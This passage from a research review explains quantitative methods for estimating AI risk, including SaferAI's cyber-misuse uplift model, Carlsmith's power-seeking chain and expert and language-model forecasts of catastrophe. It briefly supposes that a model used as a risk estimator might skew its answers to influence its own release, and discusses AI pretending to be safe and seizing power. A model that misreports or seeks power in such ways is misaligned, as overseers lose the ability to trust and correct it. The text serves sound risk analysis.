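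Wisakanto and colleagues consulted specialists in high-risk industries, who liked how the framework breaks scenarios into steps and asked for exercises to calibrate assessors. They also compared nine ways of assessing AI and gave PRA the top mark on seven of nine criteria, but a low mark for objectivity. Because they designed the framework themselves, their marks are better evidence of what it is meant to do than of how well it does it.

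As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an assessment that applies the workbook to a real AI system. The PRA for AI website describes the workbook as an alpha version and lists a detailed case study of a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) as still to come. Ziosi and colleagues, including Wisakanto and Mallah, write in their review that the use of established risk methods for the most advanced AI "remains comparatively limited".

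A first test would not be hard to run. Several teams could assess the same model without consulting each other, half with the taxonomy and half without it, and independent judges could compare their scenarios and ratings. Without such a test, a rating of 5 for one model and 6 for another is weak evidence that the second is more dangerous.

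## Estimating the added damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks

Because cybercrime predates language models, an analyst can estimate the damage from cyberattacks without AI and then how much AI adds. In December 2025, the research organisation SaferAI published a six-step method for doing this. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack and estimated the expected losses in dollars per year.

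### Four factors

The method splits the yearly damage from one kind of attack into four factors:

expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

Suppose that 20 criminal groups each attack five companies a year, and that AI then changes all four factors:

| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 20 | 25 | 1.25 |
| Attempts per group per year | 5 | 6 | 1.2 |
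| Probability of success | 4% | 12% | 3 |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.1 million | 1.1 |
| Expected damage per year | $4 million | $19.8 million | 4.95 |

The $4 million is the baseline risk, the estimated damage when attackers don't use AI. The other $15.8 million is the uplift, the increase due to AI. The number of attempts rises only from 100 to 150 and the damage per success hardly changes, but the total is almost five times higher because the increases multiply.

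Murray and colleagues calculate each factor's share of the uplift by dividing the logarithm of its ratio by the logarithm of the total ratio. Because the ratios multiply, these shares add up to 100%. The higher probability of success accounts for ln(3)/ln(4.95), or 69% of the uplift, the larger number of groups for 14%, the extra attempts per group for 11% and the extra damage for 6%. Defenders can use such figures to choose a countermeasure. Returning the success probability to 4% would reduce the damage to $6.6 million, while returning the attempts to 100 would reduce it only to $13.2 million.

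### Scenarios and baselines

The method starts with choosing scenarios, each of which combines a type of attacker, target and attack. SaferAI's lists of these types give 560 possible combinations. With advice from four cybersecurity specialists, the researchers chose nine, ranging from an amateur who redirects a company's invoices to a government that steals missile designs. They dropped combinations that were unrealistic or too similar to others, and those where they expected AI to make little difference.

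The researchers then broke each scenario into the four factors and split the probability of success further using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 objectives. They kept only the objectives whose failure would stop the attack. In the invented case, criminals might get into a company's network 40% of the time, reach valuable data in 50% of those cases, and extract a payment in 20% of the cases that remain, which gives the attack a 4% chance of success. If AI raises the first probability to 60% and the last to 40%, the chance of success rises to 12%.

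Splitting a probability makes each question easier to answer, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that it can make the model less accurate. An expert who estimates how often criminals get into a network can draw on everything they know about break-ins. If the analyst asks only about particular ways of getting in, the model leaves out the others.

In the third step, the researchers estimate the baseline, mostly from data collected before attackers used AI much. The data are poor because criminals don't publish their failures and victims often hide their losses, so a specialist reviews each baseline. To test whether the reviews catch mistakes, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one model, along with the reasons for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and a falsified number may be easier to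 spot than an honest mistake shared by the whole profession.

### From benchmark scores to inputs

The fourth step is to choose key risk indicators, which are measurable quantities used to infer the values in a risk model. The best evidence would come from trials that compare attackers with and without AI, but these are expensive, and their results go out of date when a better AI system appears. SaferAI instead looked at more than 20 benchmarks and chose two. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and the fastest human team's time on each gives a rough measure of its difficulty. BountyBench uses 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards.

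Neither benchmark measures how many criminals will attack or how much a victim will pay, so in the fifth step experts estimate how benchmark performance relates to such quantities. The researchers rank the tasks by difficulty and ask the experts, for example, "If this is the hardest task that an AI can reliably solve, how likely is it that a criminal group with full access to the AI will get into the network?" They repeat the question for progressively harder tasks. The answers might be 40% for an easy task, 45% for a moderate one and 60% for the hardest, which gives a rough curve from benchmark score to probability. When a new AI system appears, an analyst can look up its score on the curve without consulting the experts again.

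For one scenario with ten factors and five levels of difficulty, each expert answers 50 questions. Each answer consists of four numbers, which are a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lies in that range. Each expert therefore gives 200 numbers per round.

Looking up an AI system's score is also complicated, because AI systems don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. The researchers' best BountyBench result came from an OpenAI system that found five of the flaws, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. They added up these ranks to get 113, noted that the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of them. The human experts had not assessed the 14th task, so the researchers used the experts' estimates for another task, which they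 describe as 13th in the ranking but list in a table as 16th. If the table is right, they should have used a much easier task under their own rule, and the human estimates for the AI of the time are probably too high.

The scores are also old. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024, and by autumn 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the 37 tasks its developer, Anthropic, ran. The top score on BountyBench was 12.5%. If Cybench scores kept rising at the same pace, the best systems would solve about 90% of it by the end of 2026. SaferAI also made estimates for a hypothetical AI that solves every task in both benchmarks. For Cybench, at least, these are probably a better guide to the present than the estimates for late 2025.

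### Bayesian networks and fitted curves

In the last step, the researchers combine the answers in a Bayesian network, where arrows connect the variables and may not form a loop. Each variable has a table or formula for its probability given the variables that point to it.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a certain gang has a capable AI. With the AI, it gets into a network 30% of the time and, once inside, steals the data 60% of the time. Without the AI, these figures are 10% and 20%. The probability of a theft is

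(0.3 × 0.3 × 0.6) + (0.7 × 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.068

Multiplying the average probabilities of the two steps, 16% and 32%, would give only 5.1%. The network gives 6.8% because it includes the effect of AI on both steps, much as a fault tree has to include a panel that feeds both pumps. The network can also work backward. If a theft has happened, the probability that the gang had the AI rises from 30% to 79% (0.054/0.068).

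In SaferAI's networks, arrows run from the benchmark scores to the attack steps, the number of attackers and the other factors. The steps combine through AND and OR gates, as in a fault tree, and through a "choice" gate for cases where the attacker can try only one method. If two methods each work half the time, independently of each other, an attacker who can try both has a 75% chance that at least one works, while an attacker who has to choose one has a 50% chance.

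Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their networks can't calculate everything a full Bayesian network could, such as how success in one step changes the odds of success in another. The networks are closer to event trees whose probabilities change with the AI's benchmark score.

The inputs are ranges, so the researchers fit a curve to each expert's answers. For probabilities they use a beta distribution, which is flexible and never goes below zero or above one. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they use a related curve called PERT, which has a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b. Its mean is

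(a + 4m + b)/6

If the damage from an attack is most likely $1 million and the probability curve runs from $0.4 million to $4 million, the mean is $1.4 million. A curve that stops at $4 million rules out a rare attack that costs a hundred times more. Murray and colleagues say their method probably underestimates such risks and recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

A Monte Carlo simulation combines the curves. In each run, the computer picks one expert at random and draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves. Mixing different experts' answers overstated the risk at the invented plant, but it understates the risk if the same experts are pessimistic about every factor. Suppose one expert expects 200 attempts with a 10% chance of success, and another expects 100 attempts with a 2% chance. They predict 20 and 2 successful attacks, an average of 11, but mixing their answers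 freely would lower the average to 9.

### What the nine models found

Murray and colleagues found that late-2025 AI increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios:

| Attacker | Attack | Expected damage with late-2025 AI |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur with up to $1,000 | Invoice fraud | Higher (largest increase) |
| One to three criminals with about $10,000 | Data theft and extortion | Higher |
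| One to three criminals with about $10,000 | Stealing and selling login details | Higher |
| About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Knocking financial services offline | Higher |
| About ten professionals with about $1 million | Ransomware against a small company | Higher |
| About ten professionals with about $1 million | Ransomware against a large company | Lower |
| Leading cyber-capable institution | Sabotage of a regional electricity network | Higher |
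| Leading cyber-capable institution | Sabotage of a major electricity network | Higher |
| Top unit of a leading state | Espionage against an arms manufacturer | Lower |

Seven out of nine scenarios is weak evidence about cyberattacks in general, because the researchers left out scenarios in which they expected little uplift. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario, ransomware against a small company. For the other eight, a language model produced the estimates, and one specialist checked them for implausible values.

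The two decreases may be partly an artefact of the language model's ranges, which tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline and so had lower means. The model's output also gave a substantive reason for a decrease, which was that unreliable AI tools could hinder skilled attackers. In the earlier example, the most likely damage was $1 million and the mean was $1.4 million. If AI raises the most likely damage to $1.1 million but the new curve runs only from $0.8 million to $1.4 million, the mean is $1.1 million. The expected damage then falls by 21% even though the most likely damage rises by 10%. The same effect could also make the uplift in the other seven scenarios look smaller than it is.

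The researchers included small and large targets to see whether AI would let attackers take on bigger victims. They found no clear sign of this for ransomware and mixed evidence for electricity networks. None of the four factors drove the uplift in every scenario.

For the scenario with human estimates, SaferAI invited 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They gave two rounds of estimates, as the IDEA protocol requires. SaferAI says the process took eight weeks and cost $10,000. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Some thought AI would bring in new criminals, while others replied that the main obstacle is getting accepted by an established gang, rather than technical skill. LockBit, for example, had asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin.

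The human experts' uncertainty grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. The average of their risk estimates lay above the middle half of the distribution because a minority of very high values raised it substantially. Murray and colleagues warn against basing decisions on any of the exact figures. The increase in risk that the human experts predicted is plausible, since all nine would have to be badly wrong for capable AI to be no help to ransomware gangs, but the size of the increase is much less certain.

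### Using language models as experts

Repeating the human study for all nine scenarios would have cost about $90,000 and taken many months of specialists' time. The researchers therefore gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five fictional identities, such as a professional who tests companies' defences by attacking them, and asked it the same kinds of questions.

For the ransomware scenario, the language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Errors of this size compound when the estimates are multiplied. If its estimates of both the number of attackers and the damage per attack were 70% below the human figures, the total would be 0.3 × 0.3, or 9% of the human total. Its estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes less than a tenth of the human estimate.

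Its answers were also sometimes inconsistent. The researchers told it that an AI able to solve a hard task could solve all the easier ones too, so the risk should never fall as the tasks get harder, but in some cases its risk estimates did fall. The human experts made mistakes as well. One gave a figure for attackers with AI that was only a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty.

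Agreement with human experts does not show that the estimates are accurate, since nobody knows the true values. In another test, SaferAI found that its language-model estimates closely matched those of only one of two groups of human experts, so the humans also disagreed with each other.

In their review of open problems, Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, because the tool that estimates the risk is the same kind of system as the one under assessment. SaferAI's study used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an estimator, and that model's own score on Cybench helped to define the "current" level of AI. Language models may share the same errors, so if they all underrate some ability, an estimate by one of them will underrate it too. A future system might also recognise that its answers will affect whether a company releases or restricts it, and skew them accordingly.

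There is no evidence that the language model deliberately biased its estimates here. A more innocent explanation for the low estimates is that it gave little weight to puzzle-solving as evidence about real attacks, as some of the humans did. But reading a more capable system's stated reasons would not reliably reveal deliberate bias. A better safeguard is to test estimators on questions whose answers later become known, and to use systems from several developers. Five identities played by one language model add little. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the five together are worth about 1.1 independent experts.

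### Should experts just estimate the total?

In an online exchange with SaferAI's researchers, one critic questioned whether this multiplication was worthwhile. The critic suggested describing a new AI system to the experts and asking them directly how much damage it would cause in a year. The critic expected this to give better estimates, especially when the experts knew more about the system than its scores on two benchmarks. The experts could also consider things the formula omits, such as how governments would react to very high losses.

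The researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier and are more likely to interpret them the same way. If two people give different answers about total damage, they may be imagining different attacks. The researchers also pointed to three studies from 1988 to 1996, which a standard textbook cites as evidence that breaking a question down leads to better judgements. They conceded that the studies were old and might not apply to their kind of model.

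The critic was unimpressed that experts agreed more on narrow questions. If experts agree about every factor but disagree about the total, at least some of them must reject the formula that combines the factors, and the researchers have hidden that disagreement by choosing the formula themselves.

This is a strong argument against trusting the total, but a weaker one against the method as a whole, because the researchers also want to know where the risk comes from. Someone told only that the expected damage is $19.8 million can't tell whether to spend money on keeping criminals out or on discouraging ransom payments. Asking the experts directly what drives the total would help, but checking their explanations against their numbers would be harder. With separate factors, a critic who thinks AI will raise the success rate to 8% rather than 12% can see that the total falls to $13.2 million.

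The researchers said they would like to ask both kinds of question and use the direct estimates to correct the detailed model. That seems the best approach, since a large gap between the direct estimates and the model's results would show that the formula leaves out something the experts consider important. They had not done it because of the time and money it would take.

### Attackers who respond to profit

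The most important omission the critic cited was attackers' incentives. Suppose an attack costs a gang $15,000 and earns it $200,000 if it works. If the chance of success rises from 4% to 12%, the average income per attempt rises from $8,000 to $24,000, and an attack that lost money becomes profitable. The number of attempts might then rise tenfold instead of by 50%.

SaferAI's experts could allow for this when they estimated the number of attackers, but the simulation doesn't link that number to the probability of success, because it draws the factors independently once it has picked an expert and a benchmark score. This can make the damage estimate too low even without a rush of new criminals. If an expert thinks AI is equally likely to have the full effect in the invented case or no effect, the expected damage is halfway between $4 million and $19.8 million, or $11.9 million. Drawing each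 factor separately gives an average of 22.5 × 5.5 × 0.08 × $1.05 million, or $10.4 million, which is about 13% too low.

The researchers know how to add such links but have so far chosen not to, because experts would have to estimate their strength as well. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and a poor guess about how two factors are related might do more harm than leaving the link out. A reasonable compromise would be to model only the one or two links that matter most, starting with the effect of profit on the number of attacks.

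### Defences and risk thresholds

The SaferAI researchers also assume that defenders carry on as before while attackers get better tools. But companies that lose money to attacks spend more on security, and they can use AI to find flaws in their own software before criminals do, though they may be slow to install the fixes. The researchers justify this assumption by saying that attackers probably adopt AI faster. They also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, because people could still get around developers' safeguards. Both assumptions raise the estimates, whereas ignoring the effect of profit lowers them.

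AI companies often define their limits in words such as "meaningful" assistance to an attacker, which people can interpret as they like. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) instead propose using a Bayesian network to estimate the probability that a risk threshold has been crossed. Their example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. In the network, the probability that an employee opens a malicious email depends on variables describing both the attack, such as how well the AI writes, and the defence, such as email filters.

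Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment that shows why the defence matters. In 2024, Heiding and colleagues found that 54% of people clicked on a link in fully automated personalised messages, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. They also found that a language model could detect 97.25% of phishing messages without false alarms. At those click rates, a thousand ordinary messages would get 120 clicks and a thousand personalised ones would get 540. A filter with that detection rate would reduce the 540 clicks to about 15 if it protected every recipient. If it protected only half of them, about 277 would remain, more than twice as many as ordinary messages would get without a filter. A risk model that leaves out filters would give the same estimate in both cases, although a real attacker would also rewrite the messages to get past them.

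An analyst can also run a full Bayesian network backward, by assuming that the threshold has been crossed and seeing which combination of AI abilities and weak defences most probably led to it. The disadvantage is the number of inputs it needs. A yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations, unless the analyst uses a simplifying rule such as an OR gate. And because the arrows can't form a loop, the network can't directly show attackers and defenders responding to each other. The analyst would have to add separate copies of the variables for each month or year, which multiplies the inputs again.

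Jackson and colleagues have not used evidence to set the probabilities in their network, and they say there is no standard way to derive them from test results. SaferAI's method is therefore much further along, but the network is better suited to examining what a new defence would achieve. Using both might be informative. In the review of open problems, Jackson and colleagues, now writing with several of SaferAI's researchers, point out that two models can disagree widely about the yearly damage and still agree on which countermeasure would help most.

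### Checking the estimates against real attacks

SaferAI has not yet tested its models against records of actual incidents. This should be possible for cybercrime because attacks are frequent. In the invented case, the expected number of successful attacks is 4 a year without AI and 18 with it. If the true average were still 4, the chance of seeing 18 or more in a year would be less than one in a million, so one year of complete records would be enough to distinguish the two rates.

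Real records are incomplete, and a smaller uplift would be much harder to detect. If victims report 40% of attacks one year and 60% the next, the number of reports rises by half even if the number of attacks stays the same. Investigators often can't tell whether an attacker used AI. As more criminals use it routinely, there will also be fewer attacks without AI to compare with.

Individual incidents can still point to mistakes in the estimates. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in 2025 to extort 17 organisations in about a month. In SaferAI's results for late-2025 AI, the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor to the change in risk, partly because the language model predicted that criminals would hold back for fear of the police. One case doesn't refute that prediction, but several more would be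 a good reason to raise the estimate.

Researchers can also test one step of an attack at a time. They could give people with similar skills the same exercise on an isolated practice network, let half of them use AI, and compare the success rates with the experts' estimates. They would need about 95 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 40% to 60%. Recruiting that many amateurs is feasible, but members of a government's elite intelligence units are unlikely to take part.

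## Estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe

AI has never killed a large share of humanity or taken control from it, so analysts have no records like those police and insurers keep of ransomware attacks. They have estimated the probability of such a catastrophe in two main ways. Some break it into a chain of conditions and multiply their probabilities, as in an event tree. Others ask forecasters to estimate the overall probability by any method they like. SaferAI's researchers and their critic disagreed about the same choice for cybercrime, where at least some of the inputs came from data.

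Jackson and colleagues write that most research on catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative. Researchers have become good at describing scenarios but have few methods for estimating how likely each one is.

### A fault tree without numbers

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree whose top event is a global catastrophe caused by an AI far more intelligent than humans. Six conditions must all hold:

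- An AI can become superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself.
- People build an AI that is able to start doing so.
- Attempts to contain it fail.
- Attempts to give it safe goals fail.
- It does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on them.

Barrett and Baum gave none of these a probability, because they thought doing so rigorously would take much more research. The tree is still useful for finding countermeasures, since blocking any one condition prevents this kind of catastrophe. For example, review boards might stop the riskiest projects, and confinement might keep an AI from gaining power. But the tree covers only AI that improves itself, so it can't give the total risk.

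If each of the six conditions had a 50% chance of being met and they were independent, the probability of all six would be 1.6%. But an AI clever enough to escape containment would probably also be hard to deter, so assuming independence would underestimate the risk.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, put numbers on a similar argument for Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or hacking, and that make plans and understand how power would help them. Each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened:

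| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: people can build such systems at a reasonable cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: they have strong reasons to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Difficulty: safe systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Damage: some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
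| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: the loss of power ruins humanity's long-term prospects | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave Difficulty a probability of only 40%, partly because tests should reveal many dangerous systems before anyone uses them, though a system might pretend to be safe. He also gave Disempowerment 40%, because $1 trillion in damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and people might still regain control after damage on that scale.

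Carlsmith warned readers not to rely heavily on the numbers. Low and high values for the steps gave overall probabilities from about 1% to 40%, and Carlsmith's best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on mood. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the overall probability to more than 10%. The note announcing the change gave no new values for the steps, so readers can't tell from it which steps Carlsmith had come to consider more likely.

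### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy asked reviewers to assess Carlsmith's argument, and he published their comments in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Twelve reviewers' estimates of the overall probability of catastrophe ranged from about 1 in 5 million to more than 77%. The median was about 3% and the mean about 17%, but three reviewers' estimates account for most of the mean.

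The lowest estimate came from the philosopher David Thorstad, who gave Difficulty 0.1% and Disempowerment 0.5%. Those two steps alone account for a factor of 32,000 in the difference between his total and Carlsmith's. The chain is useful because it shows which steps the two would have to argue about.

Thorstad (2026) has since made part of the case in print, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. The paper examines the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad finds that none of the leading defences establishes this claim in a strong enough form to support the argument for catastrophe. If that is right, it is a good reason to doubt anyone who is nearly certain of disaster, but a lack of proof does not justify giving the claim a probability as low as one in a thousand.

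Another approach is to enter a distribution for each step instead of a single number. Bates did this in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* and got a best estimate of about 1.6%, with a better than even chance that the true risk is below 3%. The mean is the better guide for a decision, as it was for reactors, although Bates considers means misleading when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude.

### Do long chains make the answer too low?

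Nate Soares, one of the reviewers, thought Carlsmith's method made the risk look too small. Carlsmith had also given a three-step version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares assigned the same steps 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%, and suspected that even this was too low.

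Soares was appealing to the fallacy that Yudkowsky describes in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, and put his chance of success at 2%, roughly what six stages at 50% each give. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that on this reasoning Trump would still have had only a 25% chance after passing the first four stages. But a candidate who gets that far is probably stronger than expected, so the chance of passing the last two should rise.

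*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's main complaint that people don't fully imagine the world in which the earlier stages have already happened. People also tend to avoid probabilities near 100%, and small underestimates compound when multiplied. If six steps each have a true probability of 90%, the probability of all six is 53%. Estimating each step at 80% gives 26%, and estimating each at 70% gives 12%.

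A chain can also leave out other routes to the same result. Carlsmith accepts this and calls the totals lower bounds. For instance, people might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

The main reply is that multiplying the probabilities is correct as long as each is conditional on the earlier steps, as Carlsmith's are meant to be. Errors can come only from the inputs or from treating the listed steps as the only route to catastrophe. Carlsmith adds that estimating the total directly can hide how many things have to go wrong. Listing possibilities can also bias the total upward. Someone who lists ten independent ways for AI to destroy humanity and gives each a probability of only 5% gets a total of about 40%.

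One check is to ask people for an overall probability as well as a probability for each step. Daniel Kokotajlo, another reviewer, gave steps that multiply to 44% but an overall estimate of 65%. In 2023 the company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, to estimate Carlsmith's steps. Their median answers multiply to 0.2%, but their median overall estimate was 1%. Part of that gap arises from using medians, because the product of the medians need not equal the median of the products.

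These gaps suggest that chains lower some people's totals, by a factor of perhaps 1.5 to 5. This bias is serious, but much smaller than the differences between reviewers. Silver's forecast is also weak evidence of a general fallacy, because Yudkowsky singled it out when Trump was already doing well, and events with a 2% chance sometimes happen.

The superforecasters gave a 40% chance that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe, while Carlsmith gave 95%. Whether it would be a catastrophe is largely a question about values, which a good forecasting record does not qualify someone to answer.

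### Asking for the total

The Forecasting Research Institute has done much of the work on estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe by asking people directly. It ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to a post Hadshar wrote with the institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. One question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100.

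| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The participants had an incentive to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. One of them later said that their group had hardly argued, so this result may be weak evidence of what a serious discussion would achieve.

The institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and had them work on the question for eight weeks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the "concerned" group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the "sceptical" group put it at 0.12%. For a somewhat less extreme outcome, the medians were 32% and 1%. The ratio between the two groups' estimates fell from about 170 to 32, so the disagreement was partly,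 but not mostly, about how complete the disaster would be.

### Epidemics with and without AI

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute studied a smaller and nearer disaster, a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters estimated the probability of such an epidemic, then estimated it again assuming that language models had gained certain abilities.

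*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert put the risk for the year at 0.3% without assuming any new language model abilities. The estimate rose to 1.5% if models had several new abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems, and fell back to 0.4% if safeguards were also in place. The safeguards described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* include keeping the most advanced models' weights private, protecting the models against jailbreaking, and requiring companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders.

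The researchers then tested language models and found that the models already matched the virologists. The median respondent had not expected this until after 2030. The current risk is not necessarily 1.5%, because that figure also assumed other abilities. Respondents may also have treated the result as a sign of rapid progress in general, so a conditional forecast doesn't show how much of the increase the ability itself would cause.

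### The expert panel and the automated dashboard

The institute now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose size varies between surveys. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts (including computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy researchers), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

In the ninth survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave this 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also gives the answers for two assumptions about AI progress up to 2030:

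| AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

To combine such forecasts, an analyst needs to know how likely each kind of progress is, but an earlier report on the panel misstated these probabilities. According to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the organisers had asked what share of panellists would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of progress, but presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress. A forecaster who thinks rapid progress very unlikely might still expect 20% of a divided panel to choose it. The organisers corrected the wording and said that their main findings stood. The mistake does not affect the forecasts in the table, but it would affect a combined forecast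 that used those answers as weights.

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts made by language models. According to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), AIRO reports the median forecast from four of the highest-scoring models on an index of AI capabilities. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Their median probability in September for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population was 0.01% within a year, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The individual forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

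The dashboard can be updated often and cheaply, and the institute says that in July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark. This is good evidence that the model can forecast the kinds of questions on the benchmark, whose answers soon become known, but much weaker evidence that it can forecast what will happen by 2050. The four models also come from only two companies and were probably trained on many of the same texts, including earlier forecasts of AI risk, so their agreement adds little evidence that their forecasts are right.

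### Are these estimates of the same thing?

People who work in AI often estimate "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes some kind of disaster. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports estimates of about 20% from Elon Musk, 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave 10% to 20% but said that anybody who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

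Scribner notes that "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. The meaning of one person's estimate can also change when others repeat it. Scribner describes Amodei's figure as the chance of a "catastrophic outcome", while the Forecasting Research Institute reports it as a 25% chance of extinction within a few decades. In September 2026 Anthropic researchers warned of a "non-zero" chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years, a description compatible with almost any estimate, including Thorstad's.

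Surveys also differ in what they count as a catastrophe. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, but $100 billion in losses was enough to count as catastrophic.

| Estimate | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT's experts | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm | By 2030 | 10% or more for each of 18 risks |
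| LEAP experts | One event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By 2050 | 62% |
| LEAP experts | Over 10% of people die within five years | By 2050 | 2% |
| AIRO | At least 10% of people die | By 2050 | 6% |
| Carlsmith | Humans permanently lose power to AI | By 2070 | 5%, later over 10% |
| Tournament experts | Human extinction | By 2100 | 3% |
| Hinton | "Doom" | Not stated | 10% to 20% |

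Extinction cannot be more probable than the death of at least 10% of humanity, because it would include those deaths. Carlsmith's outcome is harder to rank against these two, because human loss of power and mass death could each happen without the other.

Different definitions explain why the same experts can give 62% for one disaster and 2% for another, but they don't explain every difference between estimates. If Amodei does mean extinction within a few decades, he and the LEAP experts disagree about what will happen, because his 25% is more than ten times what they gave for a much less complete disaster by 2050.

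### Narayanan and Kapoor's objections

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on any of these extinction estimates. A government must justify restricting what people may do, and Narayanan and Kapoor think no forecaster can supply that justification. They don't object to forecasting as research or for private decisions.

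An insurer can justify a probability with a reference class, such as past accidents among similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor find no suitable class for human extinction caused by AI. The industrial revolution and the extinction of animals are too different to show whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A good theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has caused a global catastrophe in modern times, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Physicists can estimate how much dust would darken the sky. AI risk depends on technology and politics, for which there is no comparable theory.

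That leaves judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that you can't tell from a forecaster's record whether they exaggerate rare risks, even if the record is good enough that people might trust them. They compare forecaster F, who always gives the true probability, with G, who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that F would need about a hundred million questions to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. So many are needed because the two forecasters differ on only 1% of the questions, and G scores only slightly worse on those.

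This calculation makes the problem look harder than it is, because F and G answer different questions, few of which concern rare events. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under the first rule. If all the questions were about events with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. Exaggeration by a factor of ten thousand is even easier to detect. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, the 3/n rule suggests that 1% was too high.

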